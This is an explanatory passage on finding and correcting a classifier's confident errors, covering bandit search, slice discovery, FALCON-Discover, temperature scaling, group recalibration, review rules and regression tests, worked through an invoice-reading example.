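### Guided search for unknown unknowns

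Confident errors are also known as unknown unknowns, because the model's high confidence gives no sign that the prediction may be wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) automated the choice of which confident predictions a person should check. Its example is a classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats. The classifier can learn to rely on colour, and will then confidently label a white dog as a cat.

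Their method first sorts the confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence. A person checks one case from each group. The method then repeatedly picks the next group to sample until the budget for checks runs out. Leaving out the cost of each check and an adjustment for groups that are running low, it picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_i}}$$

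Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the share of checks in the group that found an error, $N_i$ is the number of checks in the group and $N$ is the number in all groups. The second term is larger for groups with few checks. After 50 checks, a group with three errors in five checks scores 1.85, while a group with no errors in two checks scores 1.98, so the method would check the second group before the first. Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines.

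Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four data sets, letting it check up to 20% of the confident predictions. On the pictures of cats and dogs, the search kept returning to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the training data lacked, and rarely checked white cats. The search did better than both random selection and checking the least confident cases first.

The tests favoured the method in two ways. The researchers had created most of the errors by removing particular kinds of example from the training data, so the errors were bound to cluster. They also counted any prediction above 0.65 as confident, which is far below the threshold most operators would use. The search also works only if the features can describe the pattern. If the company's data contain nothing about how a page is arranged, no group will correspond to layout X.

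Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, point out that this search gets as much credit for another copy of a known error as for a new kind. In their test on cats and dogs, most of the first five errors from the best possible bandit search were similar-looking tabby cats near a cage. They instead score a set of discovered errors $S$ by how well it represents all the confident predictions:

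$$U = \sum_x c_x \max_{q \in S} \mathrm{sim}(x,q)$$

where $c_x$ is the confidence of prediction $x$ and $\mathrm{sim}(x,q)$ its similarity to error $q$. A near-copy of a known error adds almost nothing to this score. Their search beat the bandit methods on four data sets by this measure.

Searching for varied errors helps an operator list a model's faults, but confirming any one fault takes several similar examples. The operator could search for variety first, then collect similar cases for each error found.

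### Automated slice discovery

Slice discovery methods search a set of cases with verified labels for groups on which the model does badly. They can organise hundreds of errors that a person would struggle to sort. Most early methods represented each image as a list of numbers and grouped images whose numbers were similar. Domino (2022) also retrieves a text description of each group.

A group of similar errors may not reflect a real weakness in the model. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of images on which an object detector had done badly. The participants gave 180 descriptions of where they thought the detector failed. The researchers then found new images that matched each description and checked whether the detector did worse on them.

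Descriptions based on slices from Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, were correct more often than those based on random errors, but some were still wrong. The number of images in a slice that matched its description was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct. Different people often described the same slice differently.

For example, suppose a clerk sees 20 invoices with layout X that the invoice system misread, all from one country. The description "The system fails on invoices from this country" fits all 20, but the system reads 91% of that country's invoices correctly. A slice containing only errors doesn't show how often the same description fits correct readings. Johnson and colleagues warn that acting on a wrong description can waste effort and may even make the model worse on other groups.

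No reliable general figure exists for how often a discovered slice is real. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field lacks a standard evaluation and that error slices have no ground truth. Researchers often test their methods on slices they already know about. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports better results than other methods on a benchmark of 886 settings with known slices. Results like this may not carry over to a model with several unknown faults. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) found that models with a single planted fault are easier to test, and warns that using only those models may misrepresent performance.

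Recent methods are meant to make slices easier to understand or confirm. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person confirm whether selected cases belong to a slice, and tests this on detecting toxic text. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the search to individual objects in a picture and adds a benchmark with labelled slices.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) examines errors in models that predict human-readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use them to choose a label. The method alters each predicted concept and measures how much the final prediction changes, which identifies the concepts most likely to cause errors. It then groups the model's errors by their scores on those concepts and reports which concepts define each group. Because the model's answer depends on these concepts, the explanation is closer to the cause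 than a description written by a separate model. However, most systems already in use do not predict concepts before choosing a label.

Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some of their slices are noise. They rank slices by how similar the cases are and how often the model makes the same mistake on them. This saves time, but given Johnson and colleagues' findings about similar-looking slices, an operator should still test a highly ranked slice on new cases.

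### FALCON-Discover

Most of these methods look for errors in general. FALCON-Discover, from Cenacchi and colleagues, looks specifically for confident ones. It ranks a classifier's predictions so that a person can review the most suspicious first, using three kinds of information:

- How confident the classifier is.
- How well the training data support the prediction, meaning whether the case is typical of those data and whether its nearest neighbours have the same label.
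- How stable the prediction is when the method makes the case slightly more like its neighbours.

In its main version, a simple model learns from verified examples how to combine this information. A second version uses stability alone.

The researchers tested it on seven tabular data sets, covering tasks such as predicting incomes and filtering spam. They defined a confident error as a wrong prediction with confidence of at least 0.90, and measured what share of these errors a review of the top-ranked 20% of cases would catch. Reviewing a random 20% would catch 20% of them on average. The comparison methods included several standard recalibration methods and TrustScore, which compares a prediction with similar training examples.

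| Data set | Caught by FALCON-Discover | Caught by the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 73% | 11% |
| Bank Marketing | 74% | 21% |
| MiniBooNE | 67% | 31% |
| Nomao | 73% | 65% |
| Magic Telescope | 22% | 8% |
| Spambase | 44% | 47% |
| Phoneme | 33% | 51% |

A typical test on Adult contained 117 confident errors, and the review caught 84 of them instead of 11. The gains on the first three data sets are far too large to be due to chance. The gain on Nomao could be due to chance, and the result on Magic Telescope was no better than random review. An earlier method did better on Spambase and Phoneme, though Phoneme had very few confident errors. Some figures also vary within the paper. The main version's result on Magic Telescope, for example, is 22%, 24% or 35%, depending on the table.

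On the three best data sets, a version of Cenacchi and colleagues' method that used only the classifier's confidence caught 80% of the confident errors on average, compared with 72% for the full method. Support from the training data alone caught 33%, and stability of the classifier's answers alone caught 29%. These results don't support the explanation the researchers expected, which was that confident errors collect where a classifier has high confidence but little support from the training data or unstable answers.

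The regions that contained the largest numbers of confident errors were also well supported and stable. Their average support was between 0.93 and 0.95, where 1 means typical of the training data, and small changes to a case moved the predicted probability by only about 0.01 to 0.02. The classifier was right on 96% to 98% of the cases in these regions, unlike in layout X, where every reading is wrong. The worst region on Adult held 74% of the confident errors. This is remarkable only if the region held a much smaller share of all cases, and the region results don't show whether it did.

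Part of the gain may come from errors just above the confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a perfectly calibrated model makes 2,000 predictions below it, 2,000 at 0.92 and 6,000 at 0.99. The model will make about 160 errors at 0.92 and 60 at 0.99. Reviewing the 2,000 cases at 0.92, which are 20% of the total, catches 73% of the confident errors. Reviewing the same number starting with the most confident cases catches 9%, and starting with the least confident catches none, because those cases are all below the threshold. Reviewing the cases at 0.92 therefore does as well as FALCON-Discover did on Adult, even though this model's errors have no hidden pattern.

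The version that used only confidence could learn to review this band. Its three inputs are confidence $c$, a rescaled copy of it, and entropy $H(c)$, which falls as confidence rises above 0.5. A score of the form $a\,c + b\,H(c)$, with $b$ positive, is highest where

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = e^{a/b}$$

If $a/b$ is 2.44, the peak is at a confidence of 0.92. The comparison methods had no similar way to target confident errors. One was a model trained to predict errors of any kind, which would naturally rank the least confident cases first. It found none of the confident errors on the Adult dataset.

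A fairer test would compare FALCON-Discover with a simple review of the cases just above the threshold. That review is still useful to an operator who wants to catch as many confident errors as possible. But it would miss a recurring error made with 0.99 confidence, and it can't help with version B, where every reading has a confidence of 0.95.

### Why temperature scaling leaves the error in place

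Once an operator has found a recurring error, the most familiar correction, temperature scaling, is also the least useful. With two possible answers whose scores differ by $z$, it divides that difference by a constant $T$, so the new confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Every answer at confidence 0.97 has the same $z$, about 3.48, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose 1,000 answers have this confidence, and 960 are right while the other 40 repeat the same error. Setting $T$ to 1.09 lowers all 1,000 to 0.96. The model is now perfectly calibrated at this level, but the 40 errors still have the same confidence as the right answers. To bring the errors below a review threshold of 0.9, the operator would need a $T$ above 1.58, which would send all 1,000 answers to a person.

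With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can assign different confidences to cases that previously had the same confidence. If $T$ is 2, an answer at 0.97 falls to 0.85 when one rival has the remaining probability, and to 0.77 when three rivals share it equally. The difference depends on how the model spread the remaining probability, which may have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that temperature scaling hardly improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones in image classifiers, even when they chose $T$ using the test data.

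Some corrections made during training make a classifier's confidence less useful for telling its right answers from its errors. Zhu and colleagues tested mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of two pictures. In one network, mixup reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.041 to 0.030, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from errors, fell from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing, which stops the training targets from reaching full certainty, lowered AUROC to 0.819. Both methods made the network less confident in its right answers, so its confidence in them overlapped more with its confidence in its errors.

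Calibration can improve without this trade-off. Zhu and colleagues also trained the network towards weights where small changes have little effect, which raised AUROC to 0.938 and reduced ECE to 0.005. The method improves confidence estimates in general, but they didn't test it on a recurring error.

Cenacchi and colleagues tried giving suspicious cases more weight when they recalibrated their classifiers with Platt scaling, which also fits a single curve to all the scores. On the Adult dataset, reviewing 20% of cases then caught 2.4% of the confident errors instead of 2.2%. An effective correction has to use other information, such as the internal representation that LoRD uses or the layout of the invoice.

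### Correcting confidence by group

An operator can recalibrate each layout separately, so that the usual threshold sends invoices with layout X to a person.

A few verified cases are enough to justify distrusting a system's predictions for a group of inputs, but trusting them requires more cases. Suppose we check ten invoices that share a layout. If the system misreads all ten, its true accuracy on that layout is probably below 26%. If it reads all ten correctly, its accuracy could still be as low as 74%, so ten cases are too few to tell whether a confidence of 0.95 is justified.

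The main risk is therefore that chance errors will lead the operator to distrust good groups. Suppose a company recalibrates 200 layouts using ten verified invoices for each, and the system's true accuracy is 95% on every layout. About 17 layouts will have at least two errors by chance. If the company takes these results at face value, it will lower the confidence on those layouts to 0.8 or less and send all their invoices to a person. The company can reduce this problem by correcting a group only when the evidence is strong, or by moving the confidence only part of the way toward the observed accuracy when a group has few verified cases.

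Recalibrating groups one at a time also fails when they overlap, as in the earlier example of 5,000 invoices from one country that include all 400 with layout X. Recalibrating by country lowers the confidence on all 5,000 to 0.91. Recalibrating layout X next lowers the confidence on those 400 to zero. The other 4,600 stay at 0.91, although the system reads 99% of them correctly. A multicalibration algorithm would go on to raise their confidence to 0.99.

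Multicalibration is therefore the better choice when groups overlap. It searches so many groups that an operator should check its corrections on verified cases the algorithm hasn't used. Both methods also depend on identifying which group a new case belongs to. If the software misidentifies an invoice's layout, the invoice gets the wrong correction.

### Sending the pattern to a person

A simpler option is to send every invoice with layout X to a person, whatever the system's confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest something similar, withholding the model's prediction whenever a new case falls into a group where earlier checks found confident errors. Such a rule requires no recalibration and can start the day someone confirms the pattern.

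The table compares the options for the 10,000 invoices in version B, using the earlier costs of 20 dollars per error and 2 dollars per check. It assumes that people read the invoices correctly and leaves out the cost of retraining itself.

| Correction | Readings checked | Errors accepted | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or temperature scaling | 0 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Lower confidence on layout X, or a rule for it | 400 | 100 | 2,800 |
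| A rule for the whole country | 5,000 | about 52 | about 11,000 |
| Retraining that fixes layout X | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Same, but with new errors on 1% of other invoices | 0 | 196 | 3,920 |

A rule based on the wrong description can be worse than the errors it prevents, as the rule for the whole country is. A rule can also be too narrow. If the supplier moves its logo and the software no longer recognises the layout, the system may go back to accepting its own wrong readings. Rules can also become unnecessary. Unless someone removes the rule for layout X, people will keep checking that layout after a new model has learned to read it.

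The person can also repeat the system's mistake. The experiments on advice showed that people often accept a confident wrong answer, so the clerk should read the amount on the invoice before seeing the system's version.

### Retraining and a permanent test set

The corrections described so far change who reads the invoice. Retraining can correct the system's own reading, but only if the company also corrects its old labels. In the earlier example, clerks entered the subtotal as the total on all 400 training invoices with layout X. If the company adds 40 correct examples without correcting the old ones, 400 of the 440 invoices will still have the subtotal as their label. A model that fits these labels well will keep reporting the subtotal, with a confidence of about 0.91.

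Adding too many examples of past errors can also cause harm. Attenberg and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to a model's biggest mistakes can be catastrophic for some kinds of model, although it greatly helps others. In the table, retraining is cheaper than the rule only if it causes fewer than 40 new errors. Some side effects may be good. In *HiBug2*, fixing one slice also improved the model on slices that shared features with it. Retraining may also change the model's confidence, so the operator has to repeat any recalibration afterwards.

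For language models, supplying missing information can sometimes replace retraining. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, the confidence signal barely flagged errors until the model had the definition, and then it worked well. If a company uses "total" to mean the amount left after a deposit, it can include that definition in the model's instructions. But any change to the instructions can cause new errors on other questions, as the experiments on questions with different introductions showed, so each change needs as much testing as a new model.

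To prevent old errors from returning, an operator can keep a permanent set of cases that earlier versions got wrong. Programmers call this a regression test. Every new model, prompt or software update has to pass it before release. If a new version reads 30 out of 30 invoices with layout X correctly, its accuracy on that layout is probably above 90%. The operator should report this result separately, because 30 misread invoices in a test of 10,000 would lower overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

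The test works only if these invoices stay out of the training data. Otherwise the system may memorise their amounts and still misread new invoices with the same layout. The company also needs to add new examples to the test from time to time, since suppliers redesign their invoices.

A set of past errors can also make a new model look better than it is. In version A, all 500 errors are random, so an equally accurate new model that makes its errors independently would read about 475 of those 500 invoices correctly. It would also misread about as many invoices that the old model had read correctly, but those invoices would not be in the set. The permanent set should therefore contain several examples of each confirmed pattern, rather than every past error, and a random sample of cases that the old model got right.
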